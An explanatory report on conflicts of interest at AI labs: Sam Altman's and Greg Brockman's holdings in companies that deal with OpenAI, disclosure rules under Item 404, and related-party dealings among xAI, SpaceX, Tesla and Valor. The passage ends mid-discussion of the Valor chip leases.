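# Related-party transactions and personal investments of AI lab leaders

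## What is a related-party transaction, and why does it matter for AI safety?

A related-party transaction is a deal between a firm and a person or company close enough to that firm to influence its dealings. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has no direct shares in the company, only a tiny exposure through an old investment. But he owns about a third of Helion Energy, a start-up trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. That stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to court disclosures reported by GeekWire. OpenAI needs huge amounts of electricity for its data centres, and in March 2026 it was in advanced talks to buy an eighth of Helion's output, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

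None of this shows wrongdoing. Altman has left Helion's board, says he stays out of the negotiations, and testified that OpenAI has never bought power from the company. But he also leads a lab that decides when powerful AI systems are ready for the public, and the safety concern is that private interests this large might influence those decisions.

### The terms

Related parties include a firm's directors, officers and large owners, their families and their businesses. Accountants emphasise influence. Under the definition in Deloitte's accounting guide, *Related-Party Transactions*, someone must have enough influence over a deal that one side might not fully pursue its own interests. US securities law uses a list instead. The disclosure rule that lawyers call Item 404, published on the government's eCFR website as *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*,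 covers directors and executive officers, their spouses, parents, children, siblings and in-laws, and anyone who shares their household other than a tenant or an employee. Shareholders with 5 per cent also count, according to 2007 staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Altman is a related party of OpenAI because he runs it, and Helion is one because he owns so much of Helion.

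A contract for OpenAI to buy Helion's electricity would therefore be a related-party transaction. Under Item 404, a public company must describe any deal worth more than $120,000, including a proposed one, in which a related party has a direct or indirect material interest. A company registering to sell shares must do the same and go back two more financial years. The company must name the related party, give the approximate value of their interest and describe its policy for approving such deals, but it may still make them. A private lab does not have to disclose any of this to the public.

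Item 404 also has a gap that could matter for AI. If a leader's only interest in the other company is a shareholding of under 10 per cent, with or without a board seat, the rule treats that interest as immaterial. The 10 per cent limit applies to the combined holdings of all the firm's related parties, but there is no dollar limit. An executive who owned 9 per cent of a $100 billion chip supplier would have a $9 billion stake and might not appear in the filing. One SEC commissioner, Mark Uyeda, has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, Mondaq reports. Companies would then have fewer small deals to disclose, but the change would not affect contracts of the size AI labs sign.

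An outside holding is a leader's personal stake in a company other than the lab, such as Altman's third of Helion. It creates a conflict of interest when it could sway a decision the leader must make for others, such as which power company OpenAI should sign with. Having a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, since judges and trustees run into them through no fault of their own. The usual remedy is recusal, or stepping out of the decision. When Altman left Helion's board, he wrote that he would keep his financial interest and so "still be recused from negotiations" (Business Today, 2026).

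How much a recusal achieves depends on what it covers, because a leader who is recused from a contract can still influence the company's demand for what the contract would supply. Under cross-examination in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, Altman said that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". GeekWire reported that he also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power.

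A safety decision is a decision about whether, when or how to train, test, release, secure or halt an AI system. Holding back a finished model for another month of tests is a safety decision, but choosing an electricity supplier is not. Anyone who claims that an outside holding has damaged safety has to show how the holding affected a safety decision.

### Three kinds of conflict

Public argument about AI leaders' money tends to run together three situations in which the incentives differ.

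In the Helion case, the leader has a stake in a counterparty, meaning the company on the other side of the lab's deal. Suppose a leader owns a fraction *h* of a supplier and a fraction *s* of the lab, and the lab pays *d* dollars more than the goods are worth. The leader gains *hd* as an owner of the supplier and loses *sd* as an owner of the lab, for a net gain of (*h* − *s*)*d* before taxes. A leader who owns a third of the supplier and almost none of the lab gains about 33 cents on every dollar overpaid, while a founder who owns a third of both gains nothing. Owning no shares in the lab therefore removes the one loss that would offset the gain, even though it looks disinterested. Altman now calls his lack of equity a mistake and "trust-destroying", though the reason he gave, in Dina's account, was that most people do not think about the world that way.

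The leader can profit even if the lab pays a fair price, because a famous customer may raise what investors will pay for a start-up. Each extra billion dollars on Helion's valuation adds about $330 million to a one-third stake. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $15.5 billion in June 2026, nearly triple its January 2025 valuation, so the $1.65 billion in the court papers is well out of date. The House Oversight Committee (2026) had this sort of gain in mind when it wrote to Altman in May. It asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using charitable funds to raise the market value of companies an executive has a stake in.

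A leader's stake in the lab itself involves no counterparty and usually no related-party transaction. The committee's letter cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI co-founder had disclosed a holding of nearly $30 billion in the company, many times the size of Altman's in Helion. Such stakes are generally considered desirable under company law, since a leader who owns shares gains and loses alongside the other owners, and Item 404 requires no disclosure of a benefit that all holders of a class of shares receive in proportion. But a stake in the lab may influence a safety decision more than a related-party transaction would. If an early release would raise the lab's value, every owner has a reason to want it, and a leader with $30 billion in shares has a very strong reason. Recusal would not solve this, because a chief executive cannot sensibly step aside from every decision that affects the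 company's value.

The remaining kind of conflict belongs to a company, the supplier-investor, which owns part of a lab and also sells it chips, cloud services or finance. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has agreed to invest $5 billion more in it, with up to $20 billion to follow if Anthropic meets certain commercial milestones. Google, another cloud supplier, held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in June 2026 under a contractual cap of 15 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). By the same arithmetic as before, if Google overcharged Anthropic by a dollar, it would lose about 14 cents as an owner and keep the other 86. It might equally undercharge to help its investment grow. Payments that depend on commercial milestones also give the whole lab a reason to sell more and sell sooner, whatever its leaders own.

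One person can have more than one of these interests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has also backed Helion. His net incentive in a power deal between the two companies would depend on the relative size of his stakes in them.

### Three claims that need separate proof

Evidence about a leader's finances may support the claim that a conflict of interest exists, that a deal was unfair to the company, or that someone changed a safety decision because of the conflict. Critics often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next, and defenders often respond to a claim that is easier to rebut than the one critics made.

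A record of who owns what is nearly enough to prove that a conflict of interest exists. In Altman's case, sworn testimony and court disclosures prove that one does.

Unfairness is harder to establish. It requires knowing what the company paid, what it could have paid elsewhere and who negotiated the deal, and courts have developed exacting tests for deals with insiders. Helion has not yet delivered any power to OpenAI, so there is no delivery to judge. Altman described a 2024 agreement as an opportunity to buy later, and said he knew of a second agreement, in March 2026, but not its details. A critic could still argue that OpenAI gave up something of value in those agreements, but would need to know their terms.

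To show that a financial interest changed a safety decision, one needs evidence of what the lab would have done without it. That evidence might be meeting minutes, testimony from people in the room, or a sudden departure from the lab's own testing schedule that nothing else explains. A holding and a hasty release in the same year would only be grounds for asking questions. The exchanges over Helion that GeekWire reported from the trial concerned holdings and purchases, not the training, testing or release of any model.

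None of the three claims implies the next. A lab may buy from its chief executive's company at the market price and benefit from the deal. It may also overpay a director's firm for office space, which cheats the owners but doesn't affect the safety of its models. Existing law has more difficulty when a lab rents computing power at a fair price from a company its leader partly owns, and the leader then cuts short the testing of one model so that the machines can be fully used to train the next. The lab's owners have lost nothing on the contract, and a court that examined only the price would find nothing wrong. A financial interest can also encourage caution, since a leader with shares in a firm that tests AI systems would profit from more testing.

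### Why firms deal with insiders at all

Item 404 requires companies to disclose related-party transactions but does not ban them, and there are sound commercial reasons for that. Founders tend to invest in what they know, so the companies they own are often ones their own firm needs. A young firm may have few other willing partners. An insider may also know more. Altman took part in negotiating a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit while he held a significant stake in Reddit, and he testified that OpenAI's board had asked him to because he had the most context. That is his own account, but it describes a real trade-off, since the person with the best information often has a conflict of interest.

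Fusion power is an example of a thin market. No company has yet shown that it can produce commercially viable fusion power, so any buyer is betting on one of a handful of start-ups. Companies whose chief executives face no questions about conflicts of interest have made similar bets. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy power from Helion, and Google has a contract with a rival, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, as Axios noted. Wanting to buy fusion power therefore doesn't suggest favouritism, but the choice of supplier and the terms might, so a board would want competing offers before agreeing to them.

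Some suppliers invest in labs for a related reason. Labs need computing power on a scale that few companies can provide or finance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. A supplier that takes shares in a lab helps fund the lab's purchases and hopes to profit from its growth.

### Why an AI lab raises a further concern

When an insider deal goes bad at an ordinary company, it mostly hurts the owners, who can vote against the directors, sell their shares or sue. A bad safety decision at an AI lab may hurt people with no connection to the lab. If a company releases a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who had no vote on the release and no share price to watch for signs of trouble. Aircraft makers and chemical plants also put outsiders at risk, but they mostly work under licensing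 and inspection rules far older than any that apply to AI.

Some labs now have a share price. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, passing the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which also has an AI lab, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Listing brings disclosure and outside scrutiny. It does less to protect the hospital's patients, because a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and harm to other people lowers it only to the extent that the company is likely to pay for that harm.

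The labs' charters come closest to giving outsiders a voice. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, describes the lab as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", but those outsiders get no vote. Altman has made a comparable verbal promise, still untested, telling *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI will put its mission first after it goes public even if the shares fall "a lot".

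### Who can check a lab leader

The board of directors is the first check, because it can refuse a deal or dismiss the chief executive. At the two labs discussed here, another body has power over the board. OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control of the business in 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Fortune, 2025). Bracy (2026), in an opinion piece critical of the arrangement, writes that a special share lets the nonprofit control the board even if it sells its 26 per cent stake. At Anthropic, a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors.

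Owners can check a leader only if they have enough votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through a company of their own, and most of the shares that strategic business partners hold carry no vote. This limits the power of both supplier-investors and ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

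Regulators and legislators can demand documents, and state attorneys general oversee charities. Courts usually get involved late, but they can compel answers. In March 2026, Axios could report only that Altman's stake in Helion was sizable and its extent undisclosed. The one-third figure became public that spring, when a lawyer questioned him under oath.

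## What do OpenAI's leaders own in companies that deal with OpenAI?

On 12 May 2026 Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lead trial lawyer in *Musk v. Altman*, showed the court a list of Sam Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The list gave each stake's fair market value on 31 December 2025, and the total was more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026).

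This exhibit is the strongest evidence of Altman's outside holdings. It drew on financial disclosures in the case, and Altman confirmed the largest item, his one-third stake in Helion, under oath. But it gives values for a single day, and some of them have changed a great deal since. It also mainly shows what he owned. Evidence of the terms OpenAI agreed with each company, and of Altman's part in the deals, comes from testimony, company filings and press reports, which vary in reliability.

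Altman said in court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He also said that he let the boards of the relevant companies decide what to do, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live account of the trial. He gave more detail about Helion and Reddit. The stakes in the table come from the exhibit, except for Reddit's value in 2024, which comes from SEC filings.

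| Company | Altman's stake, 31 December 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI | Altman's stated role | Best evidence for the dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.65 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 on future power; no power bought | Raised the idea with OpenAI's board and vouched for it; recused from approving it | Sworn testimony |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Business relationship | General statement of recusal | Court exhibit |
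| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Partnership | General statement of recusal | Court exhibit, press reports |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing contract worth more than $20 billion | General statement of recusal | Cerebras' prospectus |
| Reddit (social media) | None; more than $600 million on listing in 2024 | $200 million data deal, May 2024 | Took part in the negotiations; board approved final terms | Sworn testimony |
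| Degree (known as Lattice), Humane, Software Applications, Trialspark (now Formation Bio) | Listed, but Reuters gave no values | Listed as having done business with OpenAI | General statement of recusal | Court exhibit |

Altman's four stakes with published values total about $2.5 billion, and Helion makes up roughly two thirds of that. Forbes puts his net worth at $4 billion. On those figures, well over half of his wealth was in companies that deal with OpenAI.

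The *Wall Street Journal* once estimated that Altman's full portfolio was worth at least $2.8 billion, spread over hundreds of start-ups, according to Quartz. A later *Journal* investigation, in June 2026, identified more than 80 companies and found that at least ten in which Altman had invested heavily were working with OpenAI or negotiating with it. Those figures come secondhand from a Chinese article, Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). Its title calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, so its descriptions deserve more caution than its figures.

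Altman has also borrowed against some of these shares. He secured a line of credit at JPMorgan with start-up shares and used it for further investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which retells a *Journal* report from April. Lenders commonly ask for more collateral when pledged shares lose value, so a borrower has a reason to care about the price of those shares even if he has no plans to sell them.

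### Helion

Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in 2015, though the *Journal* dates his shareholding to 2014. He became chairman of Helion's board in 2015, shortly after recruiting the company into Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he then led. His largest investment came in 2021, when he had been OpenAI's chief executive for two years. He put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round, GeekWire reported.

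Altman said in court that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it being a good deal. This was the first approach to OpenAI that he described, and he had already invested in Helion by then. That order counts in his favour on one point, but he still had a conflict of interest because he was chief executive of OpenAI, the buyer, while also being chairman of Helion, the seller, and its biggest individual backer or close to it.

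OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He could still have introduced the companies and recommended the deal before recusing himself. If so, OpenAI's board had already taken advice from someone with a financial interest in the deal, and his absence from the vote would not undo that. How much weight the directors gave his advice would depend partly on how much they knew about his stake.

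Shivon Zilis, who was on OpenAI's board when Altman raised the idea, sharply criticized the deal in court and called fusion a purely speculative technology, according to Wallstreetcn. Her opinion deserves somewhat less weight because she has children with Musk, the plaintiff. Wallstreetcn also reported that the agreement was non-binding, which would have limited what OpenAI could lose.

A more serious allegation is that Altman proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion, an investment that never happened. According to Business Today's account of the *Journal*'s reporting, Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough. The round would have valued it at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted the technology, and some avoided the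 internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. Altman had recused himself from the formal decision. These details come from press reporting that names none of the employees, and the House Oversight Committee's letter to Altman repeats them from the *Journal* without adding evidence.

The proposal made people uneasy because it would have raised the value of Altman's own stake in Helion. OpenAI would have paid $500 million for about 1.4 per cent of the company. At that price, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, up from $1.65 billion when the whole company was worth $5.4 billion.

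OpenAI declined to invest, turning down its own chief executive, as a conflict process should allow. In June 2026 other investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion, less than half the price in the proposal, so OpenAI would have had a large paper loss if it had invested at that price. That suggests the proposed price was too high, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI's participation might have persuaded other investors to pay more, and its refusal might have put some off.

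Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff, according to the same report. An investor who wants a good relationship with the head of OpenAI has a reason to support his other company, regardless of its view of fusion. OpenAI paid nothing in the deal, so examining OpenAI's own contracts would not reveal this problem.

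After declining to invest, OpenAI made a separate agreement that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This is probably the second agreement, from March 2026, which Altman said in court he knew about but not in detail. A right to buy costs OpenAI little if Helion's machines never work, but it can still be valuable to Helion, which has cited the contract to prospective investors.

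Altman left Helion's board in the same month. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left so the companies could explore future partnerships. Leaving ended his duties as a director of the seller, so he no longer owed loyalty to both sides, but he kept his Helion shares.

Those shares soon became much more valuable. Helion (2026) announced on 4 June that it had raised $465 million in a round led by Thrive Capital. Wallstreetcn puts Altman's stake after the round at $4.1 billion or more. Simply scaling up the figure in the exhibit gives about $4.6 billion. By either estimate, he gained about $2.5 billion or more on paper in about five months, and OpenAI had not yet bought any electricity from Helion.

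It is unclear how much of the gain came from the OpenAI agreement. Helion had other good news for investors, including a new plasma temperature record at its prototype and a first power plant under construction, and Microsoft was already a customer. The price is also hard to interpret because some of the investors have ties to OpenAI or Altman. Thrive is an important investor in OpenAI, and Business Today describes it as closely associated with Altman. SoftBank took part in the round too. But so did Lux Capital, Peak XV Partners and Bill Ford, the executive chairman of Ford Motor Company, and friendship with Altman alone would not explain why all of them paid that price.

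### Reddit and Cerebras

Altman admits to his most direct involvement in the case of Reddit. His holdings were worth more than $600 million the day it went public in 2024. OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit that May, and Altman took part in the negotiations. Molo told him he had an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the board would approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

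Most people would not call that a recusal, because Altman helped shape the terms even though he stepped out of the final approval. The board could reject a bad deal, but it may not have known whether a tougher negotiator would have got a better one. Altman says he took part because the talks grew out of mediation over a threatened lawsuit and the directors wanted the best-informed person there. The presence of colleagues would also have made it harder for him to favour Reddit unnoticed.

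Altman's testimony doesn't establish whether OpenAI paid too much for Reddit's data. Judging that would require comparing the price with what other AI companies were paying for similar material. Even if the price was fair, Altman's incentive went beyond the $200 million. On a $600 million holding, a 10 per cent rise in Reddit's share price was worth $60 million to him, and a well-known customer for Reddit's data could plausibly contribute to such a rise. He had sold the stake by the end of 2025.

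Altman has a small stake in Cerebras, which makes chips the size of dinner plates that run AI models very fast. Fahrutdinov reports in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* that he began investing in the company in 2017. Molo asked him in court about a $10 billion computing deal between Cerebras and OpenAI. The prospectus that Cerebras published a day later puts the figure at more than $20 billion, for a multi-year agreement announced in January 2026 under which OpenAI will deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity. The two companies will also design future models and hardware together.

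This deal transformed Cerebras, whose revenue in 2025 was nearly $510 million. During an earlier attempt to go public, investors had worried that the company depended too heavily on customers in Abu Dhabi. According to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), the contracts with OpenAI and Amazon seemed to address that worry. Cerebras later sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion before fees.

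Altman's gain from this success was small next to a holding like Helion, even on the higher estimates. The offering price was a little over twice the roughly $82 at which the prospectus values unvested staff shares at the end of 2025. At the same rate, his $3.2 million would have grown to about $7 million. Wallstreetcn reports a rise of more than sixfold in half a year, which would make the stake worth around $20 million, and Fahrutdinov's title puts it in the tens of millions. The size of a contract would therefore be a poor guide to how likely it was to distort Altman's judgement.

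OpenAI itself may have a larger financial interest in Cerebras than Altman does. Under the agreement, it can receive a stake of up to about 10 per cent in the chipmaker, and Axios noted that it can earn a good part of that without spending the full $20 billion. If Cerebras prospers, OpenAI gets back some of what it pays. The stake makes the deal easier to defend as good value for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the board compared Cerebras's price with a rival's.

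Stripe and Retro Biosciences received less attention at the trial. Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe would be about 1 per cent of the company at its $65 billion valuation when Quartz wrote about his portfolio. If OpenAI overpaid Stripe by a dollar, he would gain about a cent. Retro is much smaller, so a partnership with OpenAI could raise its value more. Wallstreetcn alleges that the partnership did raise Retro's value, but gives no earlier valuation for comparison.

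### Stoke Space, Merge Labs and older ventures

The *Journal* reported that Altman approached the rocket-maker Stoke Space in the summer of 2025 and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. The plan included data centres in space. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the family office that manages the couple's money. Spouses count as related parties, so it would not matter which of them had invested.

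Buying a company outright creates a sharper conflict of interest than buying its products, because each extra dollar of the purchase price goes straight to the shareholders, whereas an extra dollar on a supply contract reaches them only through the company's profits. People close to OpenAI said that the talks were no longer active after the press began asking about them. In February 2026 Altman had publicly called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some of those involved. The talks produced no deal, so there are no final terms to judge as good or bad for OpenAI.

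Altman helped to establish Merge Labs, which develops links between brains and computers, and sits on its board, but he owns no shares in it, according to Business Today. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge and that the two would collaborate on AI development. Even without shares, Altman has a conflict of interest, because he owes a duty to both companies and their interests diverge whenever they discuss a price. Founders may also want a venture to succeed for reasons other than money.

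The nine companies that Reuters named do not include Oklo or Rain AI, which often come up in discussions of Altman's investments. Altman chaired the board of Oklo, a developer of small nuclear reactors, until April 2025. He had invested personally in Rain AI, a chip start-up. *Wired* reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on Rain's chips. The letter was non-binding, so it is weaker evidence of dealings between the companies than a purchase would be.

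### Greg Brockman

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified a week before Altman. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reported that he disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion in OpenAI, shares in Cerebras and Helion, and a percentage of Altman's family fund. He had held the Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing buying Cerebras.

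Brockman's large stake in OpenAI makes his incentives different from Altman's. At the roughly $850 billion valuation that Business Today reported for a listing, he owns about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by a dollar, he would lose about 3.5 cents through OpenAI, so he would gain overall only if he owned more than about 3.5 per cent of Helion. The trial coverage did not include the size of his Helion or Cerebras holdings.

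Brockman's interest in the family fund raises a different concern, which is whether he could act as an independent check on Altman. Altman gave him the interest, then worth $10 million, in 2017, the year OpenAI's founders were debating whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. After Altman mentioned the arrangement to Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, Birchall wrote to Musk that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

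When Brockman was asked in court about his loyalty to Altman, he answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." The email shows that Musk's side knew of the arrangement and worried about it in 2017, which makes the concern harder to dismiss as an invention for the lawsuit. It doesn't prove that Brockman ever put Altman's interests ahead of OpenAI's, because Birchall was guessing about a future effect and worked for Musk, who was competing with Altman for control. Altman himself brought up the arrangement with Musk's office, so he didn't conceal it from them.

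The $10 million gift probably mattered more to Brockman in 2017 than it does now. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and he had no shares in it. Today the gift's original value is less than a thousandth of the value of his OpenAI stake. Through the fund, Brockman may also share in the gains on some of Altman's other investments, depending on which ones it holds.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other partners. Altman was the fund's legal owner and general partner, although it had OpenAI's name. Venture funds are usually partnerships in which limited partners supply most of the money and a general partner controls the fund, chooses the investments and normally receives a share of the profits.

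He told the court that this was temporary and that he never received any money from the fund. He said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that anyone else holding the position would have caused "adverse tax consequences". A March 2024 SEC filing showed that he no longer owned or controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, a partner there, had taken over.

If Altman received nothing from the fund, his explanation answers the charge that he used it to enrich himself. It also explains why OpenAI chose him over a colleague to own the general partner, but not why OpenAI didn't own the general partner itself. While the arrangement lasted, he legally controlled investments made in OpenAI's name, which would have been a conflict of interest even if he received no money.

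Molo also questioned Altman about his 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The interest is very small compared with his other holdings. Musk's lawyers raised it mainly to attack his honesty, the theme of much of the cross-examination. A witness's incomplete answer about a trivial holding may help a jury judge him, but it is poor evidence that the holding influenced him.

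### What a public filing would add

OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing. It had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. The technology news site The Information has since published figures from the draft, but those Wallstreetcn repeats mostly concern OpenAI's dealings with investors and suppliers such as Microsoft.

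A public S-1 would put OpenAI's own account of these deals on the record for the first time, with legal penalties for misstatements. Item 404 would also require OpenAI to describe its policy for approving such deals, the details of which it has so far kept private. An S-1 filed in 2026 or 2027 would have to cover deals going back to 2024, the year of the first Helion agreement and the Reddit deal.

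It might not cover every company in the exhibit. Altman's one-third stake in Helion is far above the rule's 10 per cent threshold. His stakes in Stripe and Cerebras are far below it, and OpenAI could leave both out unless its other related parties own enough to bring the combined stake up to the threshold. His seat on the board of Merge Labs, without any shares, would not count as a material interest either. OpenAI could choose to disclose all of them anyway.

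## How do Elon Musk's companies trade with each other?

Elon Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his outside holdings, but Musk's own AI lab, xAI, has even more ties of this kind. xAI makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. The lab buys batteries from Tesla, where Musk is also chief executive, and leases chips from the firm of a close friend who sits on SpaceX's board.

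Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, so when they agree on a price, nobody independent of him is in charge of either side. Tesla has many outside shareholders, but at SpaceX Musk has enough votes to choose the directors, so a refusal would have to come from people he can replace. OpenAI, by contrast, declined to invest in Helion even though Altman had proposed it.

### Two mergers and a listing

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, merged with xAI in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in June. According to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, Musk was an officer and director of both X and xAI when they merged, and he was running both SpaceX and the combined company when SpaceX bought it.

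The mergers also involved conflicts of interest. When one company buys another with shares, the two companies' valuations determine how much of the combined company each set of owners gets. An investor who owned SpaceX but not xAI stood to gain from a low price for xAI, while Musk had large interests in both.

SpaceX's owners took on heavy losses and debts in the merger with xAI. SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that the AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion its satellite internet business earned. xAI's debt put SpaceX in technical default on a bank credit line until the banks granted a waiver a month later. SpaceX also borrowed $20 billion in March, mostly to repay X's and xAI's old loans. The interest rate on the new loan was about 4.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent on some of xAI's notes. The merger made the lab much cheaper to finance by putting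 SpaceX's credit behind xAI's debts.

Musk would hold 83.6 per cent of the votes after the listing, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board as long as any Class B shares exist. The share counts in the prospectus imply that he would own about 46 per cent of the company. He could therefore outvote all other shareholders combined while bearing less than half of the loss from a bad decision.

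### Batteries, trucks and shares

SpaceX's S-1 contained many previously undisclosed details of these dealings, Sriram reported for Reuters in May 2026. The table lists the main ones.

| Buyer | Seller | Goods or shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Tesla | Mostly Megapack batteries | $506 million in 2025 |
| SpaceX | Tesla | Cybertrucks ($131 million) and other goods and services | $144 million in 2025 |
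| Tesla | X | Advertising | $4 million in 2025 |
| Tesla | xAI | Shares | $2 billion in early 2026 |
| Musk's trust | Current and former SpaceX staff | SpaceX shares | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| xAI (as tenant) | Valor Equity Partners | Leases of AI chips | More than $20 billion over the leases' terms |

The batteries have the clearest commercial purpose. Megapacks are large batteries that a data centre can use to steady its power supply. xAI bought $191 million worth in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). The $506 million it spent in 2025 was about 4 per cent of the AI business's capital spending that year, so an independent lab might well have made the same purchase.

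SpaceX's Cybertruck purchases are harder to explain. SpaceX bought only $4 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, then spent $131 million on Cybertrucks in 2025, enough for more than 1,000. It paid the suggested retail price, which is a reasonable defence against the charge that it overpaid, though a customer buying that many trucks would normally ask for a discount. Even if the price was fair, it's unclear whether SpaceX needed so many.

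Musk owns a larger fraction of SpaceX than of Tesla, so if SpaceX overpaid Tesla, he would lose more through SpaceX than he gained through Tesla, as in the earlier calculation for Altman and Helion. Tesla's shareholders therefore have more reason to worry that Tesla charges SpaceX too little than too much. But Musk's incentives also depend on share prices, and a large order from SpaceX could help Tesla's sales figures in a weak quarter.

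Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. At the $135 offering price, they were worth about $2.56 billion, a paper gain of 28 per cent within months. The gain doesn't prove that Tesla paid a fair price for its xAI shares, because it depended on what SpaceX paid for xAI, and Musk was on both sides of that deal too.

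Musk's purchase of staff shares raises a different problem, because a chief executive knows far more than most employees about a coming merger or listing and can better judge whether the shares are cheap. The purchases may still have suited the employees, since staff at private companies often want cash for shares they cannot easily sell.

### The Valor leases

The largest deal is with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm founded by Antonio Gracias. He lent Musk $1 million when Tesla was close to bankruptcy and later spent eight years as Tesla's lead independent director. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Valor's entities hold more than 500 million SpaceX shares. Their economic stake in the company is 4 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Roytburg puts it at 7.3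 per cent, but that is their share of the Class A stock alone. The stake was worth nearly $70 billion at the offering price, although some of that belongs to investors in Valor's funds.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, an xAI subsidiary signed three lease agreements with Valor for the chips in its data centres. In a sale and leaseback like this, a company sells equipment for cash and then rents it back. SpaceX disclosed payments to Valor of $885 million in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so Valor does not have to rely on the xAI subsidiary's credit.

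Accountants treat a sale and leaseback as a real sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment. If the lease gives most of the equipment's remaining life or value back to the seller, the sale "fails" for accounting purposes, so the seller keeps the equipment on its books and records the cash as a loan. SpaceX gave this reason for recording the two deals it completed in November 2025 and January 2026 as debt, which totaled about $9 billion at the end of March. Roytburg writes that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to treat the deals as normal leases, but she inferred this from the accounts.

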